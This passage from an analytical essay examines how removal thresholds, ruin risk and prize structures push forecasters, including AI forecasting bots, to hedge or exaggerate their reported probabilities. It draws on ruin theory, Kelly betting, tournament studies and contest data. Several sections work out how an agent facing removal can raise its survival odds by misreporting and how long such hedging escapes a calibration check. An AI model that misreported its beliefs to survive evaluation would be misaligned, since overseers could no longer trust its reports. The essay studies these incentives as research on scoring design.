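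An endangered agent faces similar jumps. With 0.12 allowed, it survives up to 3 misses in 25 questions whether it reports 80% or 86%, so its chance of survival is 23%. Over 29 questions, reporting 86% lets it survive a fourth miss, which doubles its chance from 14% to 28%.

Even at 25 questions with 0.20 allowed, an agent can improve on honest reporting by varying its reports. If it reports 50% on two questions, which adds exactly 0.5 to its total penalty, and 75% on the other 23, it can miss up to 6 of those 23 and stay within the limit. Its chance of doing so is 84%, compared with 78% under honest reporting. This is a milder version of reporting 100% and 50% on the two events.

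*Safety Third* suggests correcting the normal approximation for skew (a longer tail on one side). That wouldn't help to choose between common reports here, because every common report above 50% gives losses with the same skew. The jumps occur because the limit on misses has to be a whole number.

### How long hedging can go unnoticed

The variance formula also gives a test for misreporting. At an honest report, the variance is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)², which appears in Spiegelhalter's z statistic, a standard check of calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the statistic's formula. It is the total Brier loss minus the total expected if the reports were calibrated, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For calibrated reports, the statistic is usually between about −2 and 2.

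An agent that correctly believes 80% but reports 72% has a lower loss than its reports imply, because the events happen more often than it says. Over 25 questions, though, its test statistic averages only about −0.85, well within the normal range. It takes about 130 questions for the average to reach −1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Even then, the test doesn't show whether the agent is hedging to stay above the cutoff or honestly believes 72% and is wrong.

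## Running down a reserve over repeated forecasts

A firm that checks an agent's total only after the last question gives the agent time to recover from a bad start. Suppose instead that the firm removes the agent the first time its balance falls below zero. The agent starts with a reserve of 2 points and gains 0.2 points per question, and its Brier loss on each question is subtracted from the balance. If it believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80%, it gains 0.16 points when the event happens and loses 0.44 when it doesn't. Its balance grows by 0.04 points per question on average, but a run of misses near the start could still take it below zero.

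Insurers have the same problem, because a cluster of claims can exhaust a sound company's reserve even when premiums come in steadily. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a mathematical model of this in 1903, and Harald Cramér republished his work in the 1930s. It grew into a field called ruin theory, where ruin means the balance falls below zero.

### Lundberg's bound

Lundberg found a limit on the chance that ruin ever happens, however long the agent keeps forecasting:

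chance of ruin ≤ e^(−RB)

Here B is the reserve and R measures how safe the agent's gains are. If G is the gain on one question (negative for a loss), R is the positive number that makes the average of e^(−RG) equal to 1. This expression counts losses more heavily than gains, and more so as R rises, so R reflects how heavily losses must count to cancel out the agent's average advantage. An agent with no average advantage has no positive R.

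Schmidt (1989) gives an elementary proof in *A Note on Positive Supermartingales in Ruin Theory*. In outline, e^(−RG) averages 1, so the average of e^(−R × balance) stays the same from one question to the next. This average starts at e^(−RB). At ruin the balance is negative, so e^(−R × balance) is above 1. If the chance of ruin were higher than e^(−RB), the ruined cases alone would push the average above its starting value.

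For the honest agent, the condition on R is

0.8 × e^(−0.16R) + 0.2 × e^(0.44R) = 1

The solution is R ≈ 1.21, so with a reserve of 2, the chance of ruin is at most 8.8%. If the agent reports 66% instead, it gains 0.084 on a hit and loses 0.236 on a miss. This raises R to about 2.19 and lowers the bound on the chance of ruin to 1.3%. Hedging halves the average gain but cuts the variance of the loss by about 72%.

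To show that hedging lowers the chance of ruin, we need a lower bound for the honest agent as well as an upper bound for the hedging agent. The honest agent's upper bound is too high only because ruin leaves its balance somewhat below zero, and one miss can take it at most 0.44 below. Its true chance of ruin is therefore at least 5.1%, while the hedging agent's is at most 1.3%, so hedging removes roughly three quarters of the risk or more.

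### Why the best report is hedged

To get the lowest bound, the agent should choose the report with the highest R. Write p for its belief, r for its report and g for the points it gains per question. Then R solves

e^(−gR) × [p × e^(R(1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × e^(Rr²)] = 1

At the best report, a tiny change in r must leave the left side unchanged. Otherwise the agent could push the left side below 1, which would leave room for a higher R. Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives

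r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × e^(−R(2r − 1))

If the belief is above 50%, the best report lies between 50% and the belief. The odds of the best report equal the odds of the belief multiplied by a correction. If the report were equal to the belief or higher, the correction would be less than 1, which would put the report below the belief, a contradiction. If the report were 50% or lower, the correction would be at least 1, which would put the report at or above the belief, and that is also impossible. The same argument with the directions reversed shows that the best report for a belief below 50% lies between the belief and 50%.

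This holds whenever honest reporting gains points on average, because R is then positive. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the reserve, so an agent seeking the lowest bound should hedge just as much with a large reserve as with a small one. If the gain is 0.25 or more per question, an agent that always reports 50% never loses points, so the problem disappears.

For a gain of 0.2 per question and a reserve of 2, the results for three agents, each with the same belief on every question, are:

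| Belief | Best report | Bound on ruin if honest | Bound on ruin at best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 36% | 28% |
| 80% | 66% | 8.8% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 61% | 0.9% | 0.00002% |

The three agents' reports are in the reverse order of their beliefs, because the agent with the strongest belief has the most room to trade average gain for safety and so hedges the most. Within one agent's forecasts, a higher belief still always gets a higher report, because the same R applies to every question.

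When bad luck ruins an agent with a large reserve, the events it forecast will typically have happened less often than it believed. Its best report is the one that would be honest if events happened at that lower rate. The agent that believes 80% reports 66%, for example, and the events happen about 66% of the time in the runs that end in ruin.

### When the agent expects to lose

If the agent gains only 0.12 per question, honest reporting loses 0.04 on average and every other report loses more. An agent that keeps forecasting will eventually exhaust its reserve, even if it switches between reports. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies agents that learn which of several options gives the highest reward and must stop when their budget runs out. It notes that if each option alone is certain to exhaust the budget, so is any way of combining them.

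The agent can still delay ruin, and it does so best by being roughly honest. The average number of questions it lasts is its reserve plus the average amount by which it ends up below zero, all divided by its average loss per question. With a reserve of 2, the honest agent lasts between 50 and 63 questions on average. Reporting 60% or 100% doubles its average loss, so it lasts on average at most 28 questions if it reports 60% and at most 36 if it reports 100%.

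An agent that needs to reach a target before ruin has a different problem, which Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. (Savage also described scoring rules as menus of bets.) In their set-up, as Shepp (2009) recalls it, the mafia will kill a gambler who doesn't repay a debt, and the gambler can raise the money only at a casino.

Suppose the gambler has 5 units and needs 10. Each bet wins or loses the amount staked. Under timid play, the gambler stakes 1 unit at a time until reaching 10 or 0. Under bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less, so here a single bet of 5 units decides the matter. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, derives the success rate of timid play. With a chance w of winning each bet, it comes to

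1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w)⁵)

| Chance of winning each bet | Timid play succeeds | Bold play succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 12% | 40% |

Timid play takes about 19 bets on average, whether the chance of winning each bet is 60% or 40%. At 40%, the gambler loses an average of 0.2 units for every unit staked, so timid play loses about 3.8 units on average, while a single bet of 5 units loses only 1. At 60%, the gambler gains an average of 0.2 units for every unit staked, so a larger number of smaller bets makes success more likely. Stakes of half a unit would raise the success rate from 88% to 98%.

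Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the bets are unfavourable. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg (2018) credits Ross with showing that timid play is best when the bets are favourable and made in whole units. If the casino limits the stakes, however, bold play is not always best for unfavourable bets. Schweinsberg proves that for some limits, at any chance of winning below 50%, a gambler with certain fortunes does better by staking slightly less than the bold amount.

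A forecaster faces a limit of this kind, because the Brier loss never exceeds 1. Its bets also get worse as it exaggerates, since misreporting adds to its average loss, whereas the casino takes the same share of every stake. The theorem therefore doesn't determine exactly what a forecaster should report. But an agent that loses on average should still try to reach its target in few questions, for the same reason that a gambler should play boldly.

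### Surviving until a deadline

A deadline can make an agent report probabilities that are either closer to 50% or more extreme than it believes, depending on its balance. Suppose it believes 80% on each of five remaining questions and gains 0.12 points per question. If it has 0.65 points, it can report 50% every time, lose a net 0.13 points on each question and be sure of surviving.

If the agent's balance is zero, reporting 50% on the next question would mean immediate removal. Honest reporting earns 0.08 points per hit and loses 0.52 per miss, which is more than four hits can earn. The honest agent therefore survives only if all five events happen, which has a 33% chance. Without changing its beliefs, the agent can improve its chances by exaggerating at first, reporting 100% on the first three questions. If all three events happen, it has 0.36 points, enough to hedge by reporting 50% on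 the last two and survive whatever happens. This plan works 51% of the time.

### The log score as a bettor's wealth

Under the log score, there is a kind of running balance for which honesty is the best policy. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how a gambler should divide wealth among repeated bets to make it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a bookmaker's odds imply a probability m. A bettor divides all its wealth between the two outcomes, putting a share q on the event happening and 1 − q on it not happening. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of q/m, and the logarithm of its wealth changes by

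ln q − ln m

This is the bettor's log score minus the bookmaker's. The same is true if the event doesn't happen, with 1 − q and 1 − m in place of q and m. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out this link for a gambler who bets optimally, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it to express forecast quality as growth in wealth. Since the log score is strictly proper, the bettor's log wealth grows fastest on average when q equals its belief.

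At even odds, a Kelly bettor with a belief of 80% puts 80% of its wealth on the event and 20% against it. This is equivalent to staking 60% on the event and keeping the other 40%, which matches the Kelly stake given in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), (p − m)/(1 − m), where p is the belief and m is the market price. Hsieh and Barmish (2017) note in *On Kelly Betting* that a bettor that maximized its average wealth instead of its average log wealth would stake as much as it was allowed to, even on a coin only slightly biased in its favour.

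A Kelly bettor never loses everything, because it never bets all its wealth, but it can easily fall below a fixed minimum. In the example, one miss leaves it with 40% of its wealth. If a firm removes any bettor that falls below half its starting wealth, the bettor in the example has a 20% chance of removal on the first bet alone.

Lundberg's bound shows how large the risk can get. The bettor's log wealth is a running balance, so R is the number for which the growth factor raised to the power −R averages 1. For an honest bettor whose belief differs from the bookmaker's, R is exactly 1, because

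p × m/p + (1 − p) × (1 − m)/(1 − p) = 1

The chance of ever falling to a fraction α of its starting wealth is therefore at most α, whatever the belief and the odds. For example, the chance of ever falling to half is at most 50%.

*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) uses the same kind of bound to find bets that grow wealth quickly without too much risk of a large fall. Suppose the bettor wants at most a 10% chance of ever falling below half its starting wealth. R must then be ln 0.1/ln 0.5, or about 3.32. At even odds, the largest stake that meets this condition is about 30% of the bettor's wealth, half the Kelly stake. Betting this smaller stake lowers the average growth in log wealth from 0.193 to 0.140 per bet.

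A stake of 30% at even odds corresponds to a report of about 65%. So a forecaster that believes 80% has a reason to report 65% if its employer will remove it when its total log score falls more than ln 2 behind that of a rival who always says 50%. Hedging here means reporting a probability closer to the rival's. If the forecaster cared only about keeping its place, it would copy the rival and never fall behind.

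When the agent must keep a minimum balance, swings in growth matter as well as the average, and the agent can reduce those swings by misreporting. Busseti and his coauthors found in simulations that their method gave faster growth than scaling down every Kelly bet, for the same risk of a large fall. With only two outcomes, as here, the two approaches give the same bets.

### The energy-budget rule

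The bird that needs enough food to survive a winter night can also adjust its choices as the day goes on. Under the energy-budget rule, which Stephens set out in 1981, it chooses the steady source of food if it expects to have enough by dusk, and the variable one if it doesn't. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain that the rule still holds when the bird can choose again after each feeding. It compares its current forecast for dusk with the amount it needs.

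Some of the best evidence comes from *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981), which extended the earlier experiment with yellow-eyed juncos to four dark-eyed juncos kept in aviaries at 10°C. In a typical choice, one dish always held three seeds and the other had an even chance of holding none or six. Caraco controlled the birds' energy budgets by varying how long they went without food beforehand and how fast he fed them afterwards. Each experiment had 24 trials for learning about the two dishes and 25 for choosing between them.

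| Expected energy by the end of the day | Preferred fixed reward | No clear preference | Preferred variable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than needed | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Just enough | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Less than needed | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The reversal is striking, but the 84 experiments involved only four birds. Caraco also reports a reviewer's objection that these birds faced a sudden shortage in an otherwise good environment, and that animals used to constant scarcity might behave differently. Under constant scarcity, a bird might do better to save energy than to gamble.

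Later studies have mostly failed to find the same switch. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. Lim and colleagues reply that a rival theory, in which animals always avoid variable amounts of food because of how they remember quantities, does no better, since only 8 of the same 35 studies found consistent risk aversion. They add that the negative results tend to come from larger species, for which one day's shortage of food is less dangerous.

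The rule predicts that an animal already short of food will never switch to the steady source after a bad result from the variable one, because the bad result leaves it even further behind. Yet Houston and Rosenström report that monkeys and people often leave an option after it gives a poor result. They think the rule is more open to criticism on evidence like this than on its logic.

They also warn against concluding that an animal with low reserves should always gamble. The ruin calculation supports this warning, because an agent with a small balance and a favourable game still gets its lowest bound on ruin by hedging. Gambling becomes worthwhile when the animal expects to miss a requirement, such as the energy it needs at dusk.

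A bird can also starve during the day, before it reaches that requirement. Lim and colleagues describe a model with both dangers, in which a bird that expects to fall short by dusk may still do best to choose the steady source. This is most likely when its reserves are dangerously low and many hours of daylight remain. As dusk approaches, the bird is less likely to starve before nightfall, and the variable source becomes the better choice. Similarly, a forecaster who must keep a minimum balance all year and reach a higher target by the end could do best to hedge in the spring and exaggerate in December.

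## Competing for rank against other forecasters

In most forecasting contests, a forecaster wins by scoring better than its rivals, so the score it needs depends on their reports as well as on the events.

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) analyses paying employees by rank. In its model, two workers compete for a fixed winner's prize and a fixed loser's prize. Each worker's output is skill plus luck, and the higher output wins, however small the margin. The gap between the prizes gives the workers a reason to improve their skills. Suppose one more unit of skill adds $100 to a worker's output and one percentage point to the chance of winning. With a prize gap of $10,000, that unit earns the worker $100 on average, the same as if the firm paid for output directly. A firm may prefer to pay by rank when it is easier to tell which worker produced more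 than to measure how much each produced.

Workers in Lazear and Rosen's model can't change how much luck matters, and Lazear and Rosen left the case where they can for "some other occasion". Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let workers choose the spread of their output as well as its average, and found that they took too much risk and made little effort. Forecasters can also change the spread of their scores on every question, because a small misreport changes the variance of the Brier loss much more than its mean.

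Giving the whole prize budget to the top performer can still maximize expected effort when contestants choose their own risk. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) show this for many kinds of effort cost in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. Their finding is compatible with Hvide's result, since risk-taking could reduce effort under every division of the prizes and a single prize could still produce more effort than the others. Witkowski and colleagues mention two other reasons for organizers of forecasting contests to prefer one large prize, which are publicity and the cost of making many small payments.

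### How many contestants win

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, find that contestants should take more risk when fewer than half of them can win, and less when more than half can.

In a large field of equally good contestants whose scores follow a bell curve, a contestant needs a score at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average to finish in the top 10%. If only the top 10% win, a contestant that doubles the standard deviation of its own score, with the same average, raises its chance of winning from 10% to 26%. If the top 90% win, the same change raises its chance of losing from 10% to 26%, while halving the standard deviation lowers that chance to 0.5%. The same reasoning applies to truncation selection, which keeps a fixed share of a population of learning agents.

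*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) finds that when contestants are unequal, one in a weak position should maximize variability and one in a strong position should minimize it. For positions in between, a moderate amount is sometimes best. So a forecaster who is far ahead may do best to hedge even if there is only one prize.

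Rank also depends on how closely a contestant's score moves with the scores of others. Gaba and his coauthors find that contestants should try to make their scores move less closely with the others when few can win, and more closely when many can. Forecasters can control this through the probabilities they report, since two forecasters who report the same probabilities always get the same score.

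The mathematician Niall MacKay protected a lead this way, perhaps without meaning to. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, he describes a 2010 football prediction tournament in his department, which he was leading with a few games to go. He switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, and noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers'. His head of department, who was second, had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along. Because both were then giving nearly the same forecasts, the gap between them could hardly change, and MacKay won.

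### Two forecasters and one event

With only one event, a small difference in belief can produce a large incentive to exaggerate. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. The second forecaster can respond by reporting an even higher number, which pushes both reports toward 100%.

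Even a forecaster with no information can benefit from exaggerating. Monroe and colleagues analyse a contest in which one forecaster knows that an event has, say, a 90% chance, while the other knows only that both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand. If both reported honestly, the uninformed forecaster would win 10% of the time. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed forecaster reports 100% and the uninformed one tosses a coin to decide whether to report 0% or 100%. The uninformed forecaster then wins 30% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

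Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models such forecasters and finds that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their beliefs.

A simplified version shows how far. Suppose an agent with belief p loses its Brier loss and gains a bonus of w for beating one rival, whose report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 whatever the outcome. If the event happens, a report of q beats the rival with probability q, and if it doesn't, with probability 1 − q. The agent's expected reward is therefore

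−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + w[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives

q = p + w(2p − 1)/2

With a bonus of 0.2, an agent that believes 80% should report 86%, and one that believes 50% should report 50%.

A reader who takes such reports at face value will think the forecasters are overconfident, even if their beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a reader who adjusts correctly for the exaggeration can still get calibrated probabilities. In the simplified version, a reader who knows the bonus can work back from a report of 86% to a belief of 80%. But every agent whose belief is above about 92% reports 100%, so the reader can't tell those beliefs apart even after adjusting.

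### Why a fixed winning rule can't always reward honesty

Changing the scoring rule doesn't completely solve the problem. A contest is strictly incentive compatible if honesty gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever the forecaster believes about the events and its rivals. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, in which the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, has this property.

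The proof works by counting the ways a report can win. If the rivals' reports are fixed, there is one event, and the rule is deterministic, then a given report either always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but only four patterns are possible, so at least two reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning by reporting the other. More events allow more patterns, but still a finite number.

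A contest can get around this limit by choosing its winner by lottery, with odds that depend on the scores.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference for honesty. A contest that always gave the prize to the same person would give forecasters no reason either to lie or to be honest. The number of different sets of outcomes in which a report could win grows from 4 with one event to 256 with three and more than 10³⁰⁸ with ten. Two reports that win in the same cases could therefore be very close together in a long contest, so the theorem doesn't show that forecasters will misreport by much.

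### Whether more questions restore honesty

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, acknowledges that a player who cares only about winning does best to misreport under the usual scoring. Organizers often rely on long contests to keep forecasters honest. Aldous states the usual view that honesty is best in the long run under the Brier loss. The expected score penalty for misreporting grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

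Both can be true, as a simple case shows. Suppose each forecaster reports the same probability r on every question, and a share h of the events happens. The forecaster's average Brier loss has the same form as the expected loss, with h in place of the belief:

(r − h)² + h(1 − h)

The last term is the same for everyone, so the forecaster whose report is closest to h wins. With one event, h is either 0 or 1, which is why the two forecasters above keep moving their reports closer to certainty.

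Suppose an agent correctly believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening, and its two rivals report 78% and 82%. Over 25 questions, if the agent honestly reports 80%, it wins only if exactly 20 events happen, which has a 20% chance. If it reports 83%, it wins if 21 or more happen, which has a 42% chance. Over 400 questions, the share of events that happen is usually much closer to 80%, so the agent wins about 38% of the time by reporting 80% and only about 11% by reporting 83%, counting ties as half.

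So more questions can restore honest reporting, but the number needed depends on how close the rivals' reports are to 80%. If they were four times closer, the agent would need sixteen times as many questions.

### When the best forecaster hedges

Adding more questions doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if one forecaster is much better than the rest. In the main example from Monroe and colleagues, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always 90% or 10%. The others know nothing and report 50%. If we word each question so that "yes" is the more likely answer, the informed forecaster always believes "yes" has a 90% chance.

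Each uninformed rival has a total loss of 8 over 32 events. The informed forecaster can miss up to 9 events and still beat the rivals if it reports its actual belief of 90%. If it reports 70%, halfway between its belief and the rivals' reports, it can miss up to 12.

Moving halfway, from 90% to 70%, never turns a win into a loss. When exactly 30% of the events are misses, reports of 90% and 50% both have an average loss of 0.25, while a report of 70% has a loss of 0.21. With fewer misses, 70% still beats 50%, and with more, it does better than 90%. The margin at 30% misses is wide enough to allow for some variation in the reports. According to Monroe and colleagues, with at least 32 events the informed forecaster does strictly better by moving 20 percentage points on every event than by staying within an average of about 4 points of its honest reports, as long as the rivals stay that close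 to theirs.

The theorem also covers other beliefs. It requires at least 21 events, a large enough gap between the informed forecaster's beliefs and 50%, and reports that aren't too far from honest. These conditions are stricter than the example suggests, since beliefs of 90% meet them only when there are about 2,300 or more events. Under these conditions, no equilibrium is close to honest, however many events there are.

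If the rivals report exactly 50%, the informed forecaster can do even better by reporting 51%, which allows 15 misses out of 32. But stopping halfway also works if the rivals' reports vary a little.

The gain is tiny, however, because an honest forecaster in this example has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of losing. Reporting 70% cuts that to about 1 in 180,000, and both chances shrink further with more events. A learner shaped only by past results would almost never see the difference, as with a lenient cutoff over a long record.

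### When two forecasters are nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will report almost honestly if they are uncertain enough about the result. Ties must be very unlikely, and the difference between their scores must be random enough whatever they report. Neither can expect to be far ahead or far behind, which roughly means that each must think its chance of winning is between 20% and 80%.

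The proof treats the chance of winning as an S-shaped curve that rises with a forecaster's lead. One question can change the lead by at most 1 point. Near the middle of a wide curve, a stretch that short is almost straight, so each extra fraction of a point adds about the same chance of winning. A forecaster who wants to win then does best to maximize its expected score, which under the Brier loss means reporting its true beliefs.

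More events make the curve wider, so the largest misreport that the theorem allows gets smaller. It is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events. But more events also separate forecasters of different ability. Eventually the better forecaster expects to win almost every time and has a reason to hedge again.

With three or more forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others. Even among equals, everyone should then expect to be behind the eventual leader, which favours extremising. Monroe and colleagues think this is usual in real contests, where several good forecasters compete at the top. A recent contest between AI forecasting systems fits that description. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, none of the top ten bots in a field of 173 clearly stood out from the others.

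### Luck in a large field

Forecasters can benefit from errors even when they aren't trying to improve their rank. Aldous simulated contests in which 300 people forecast 100 events and never adjusted their reports to place higher. Their typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. When two contestants' typical errors differed by 5 points, the more accurate one scored better about three times in four. But the overall winner was most often around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

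The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The forecasts of less accurate contestants varied more, and in a large group some had errors that happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. When Aldous gave every contestant a typical error of at least 10 points, the more accurate ones won more often than the less accurate ones, though still less reliably than one might expect.

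Aldous gives an example in which every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster's total loss over 100 events is always 25. A contestant who reports 40% or 60% at random has an expected loss of 26, but a roughly 15% chance of beating 25. With 300 contestants, Aldous expects the winner's loss to be around 23. The perfect forecaster could reach that only by adding errors on purpose. Reporting 36% or 64% at random would give it about a 0.2% chance of a loss of 23 or less.

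These simulations probably exaggerate the advantage of being inaccurate, because they model contestants' errors as independent. Aldous points out that real forecasters rely on much of the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Winning a basketball contest

Kaggle, which runs machine-learning contests, holds an annual competition to predict American college basketball games. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, openly described how he designed his entry to win. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five places, which earned a prize. He beat more than 440 other competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

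Landgraf simulated the tournament and the competing submissions 10,000 times. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post, he estimated that his honest forecasts had a 15% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25% for his optimized submission. But the 25% was for two entries, which the rules allowed, so some of the gain may have come from having a second entry. We also can't judge how accurate his estimates were from one win.

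Other entrants had reached similar conclusions with less modelling. Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341 teams in that year's contest, advised entrants to "gamble more" by manually adjusting their predictions for a few games. He observed that most of the top teams had done this, as had most of the bottom ones. Looking only at the winners would therefore leave out the gambles that failed.

### Incentives on forecasting platforms

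In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen examined the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus in 2021. They simulated a small tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions about numerical quantities. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly, and 17.3% of the time when it distorted its forecasts on two questions. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

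In simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters with the same skill did worst, behind even the unskilled group.

Ranking also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on no more than 16% of the questions they forecast. One of the ten said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, because it was better for them not to share.

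Some platforms compared each forecaster's Brier loss with the average loss of the others, which rewarded copying the crowd. Suppose two forecasters report 60% and 100%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, reports their average, 80%. If the event happens, the third forecaster loses 0.04 and the others lose 0.08 on average. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.64 and 0.68. The third forecaster beats the others' average by 0.04 either way. Copying also makes the crowd's average slower to respond to new information.

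Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell had a separate problem that would have distorted forecasts even without any ranking. They averaged each forecaster's loss over the time that a question was open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens two weeks after a question opens, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks counts in full. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected loss from an early report of q is therefore

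0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

This is lowest when q is about 74%, even though the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. The mistake has the same effect as multiplying the Brier loss by a different number for each outcome. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It said it had raised the problem during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but other participants had voted against fixing it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for its best forecasters used a proper scoring rule.

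### Prizes for AI forecasters

Metaculus runs regular prize tournaments for AI forecasting bots. The number of bots grew from 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 173 in spring 2026, and Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) had a prize pool of $58,000. These tournaments pay many entrants, which should encourage less gambling than a single prize would, but the prizes still rise faster than the scores.

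On one leaderboard for the series, Metaculus sets prizes in proportion to each bot's "take", which is its total score squared. The top bot scored 4,020 and won $9,658, while the second scored 2,737 and won $4,477, so a 47% higher score earned a 116% larger prize.

Squaring the score rewards variance, because the average of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. At this leaderboard's rates, a bot that always scores 1,000 wins about $600. A bot with an even chance of scoring 0 or 2,000 wins about $1,200 on average, assuming it is too small a part of the field to change the rates much.

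A bot's earnings also cannot fall below zero, even if its total score is negative, because entry is free under the Metaculus rules. This makes gambling more attractive to weaker bots. Suppose a gamble moves a bot's score up or down by 1,000 points with equal chances, but also lowers its average. A bot that would otherwise score 1,000 could give up almost 590 points of its average and still expect to earn as much as it would without the gamble. A bot that would otherwise score 4,000 could give up only about 130.

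The spring 2026 tournament allows only one prize-eligible bot per user, so a user can't enter several bots that take different gambles and win a prize with whichever gamble succeeds. Landgraf's second entry in the basketball contest could have given him this kind of advantage.

Some contests also prevent entrants from reacting to the standings. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which admits bots as well as people, has a prize pool of $10,000 and ranks entrants only on the forecasts they have in place on 17 January. Entrants therefore can't switch in the autumn to copying a rival if they are ahead, as MacKay in effect did, or to gambling if they are behind. They can still exaggerate from the beginning if they expect that an honest entry won't win.

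## How forecasters behave when their jobs are at risk

Financial analysts are a good test of these ideas because they forecast all the time and can lose their jobs for forecasting badly. Analysts at brokerage houses predict companies' earnings, and the I/B/E/S database records their forecasts. Researchers can compare each forecast with the company's actual earnings and with the consensus, which is usually the average of other analysts' forecasts. A forecast far from the consensus is called bold.

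These forecasts are amounts of money, not probabilities. Hedging here means moving a forecast towards the consensus, and the equivalent of extremising is reporting a forecast further from the consensus than one's actual belief.

Accuracy affects analysts' careers, but not through a sharp cutoff. Kubik and Hong (2000) found in *Measuring the Career Concerns of Security Analysts* that high-status brokerage houses were more likely than others to dismiss analysts who had forecast poorly. But Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that, among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when the analyst's own house had underwritten the company's shares. Rewards for optimism can therefore give an analyst a reason to misreport that is unrelated to her score.

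### Why a cautious forecast may be honest

Suppose the consensus forecast for a company is $1.00 a share and an analyst's own research suggests $1.20. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent, her best forecast is $1.10. If the consensus instead has a quarter of the error variance of her research, her best forecast is $1.04. Both forecasts are honest, but a researcher who measures boldness by distance from the consensus will call the first one bolder.

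Bold forecasts seem to reflect information. Clement and Tse (2005) found that they were more accurate on average than forecasts near the consensus, and that analysts with more experience or a better record were more likely to make them. Vulnerable analysts who stay near the consensus may therefore do so simply because they know less.

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) is the best-known study of how forecasters behave when their jobs are at risk. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, even at the same level of accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, but the main difficulty with the study is that they could be expected to do so either because they knew about these penalties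 or because they had less information of their own.

Analysts who make bold forecasts are penalized more than equally accurate analysts who stay close to the consensus. This discourages gambling, so an analyst who expects to miss a cutoff may still do better to stay with the crowd.

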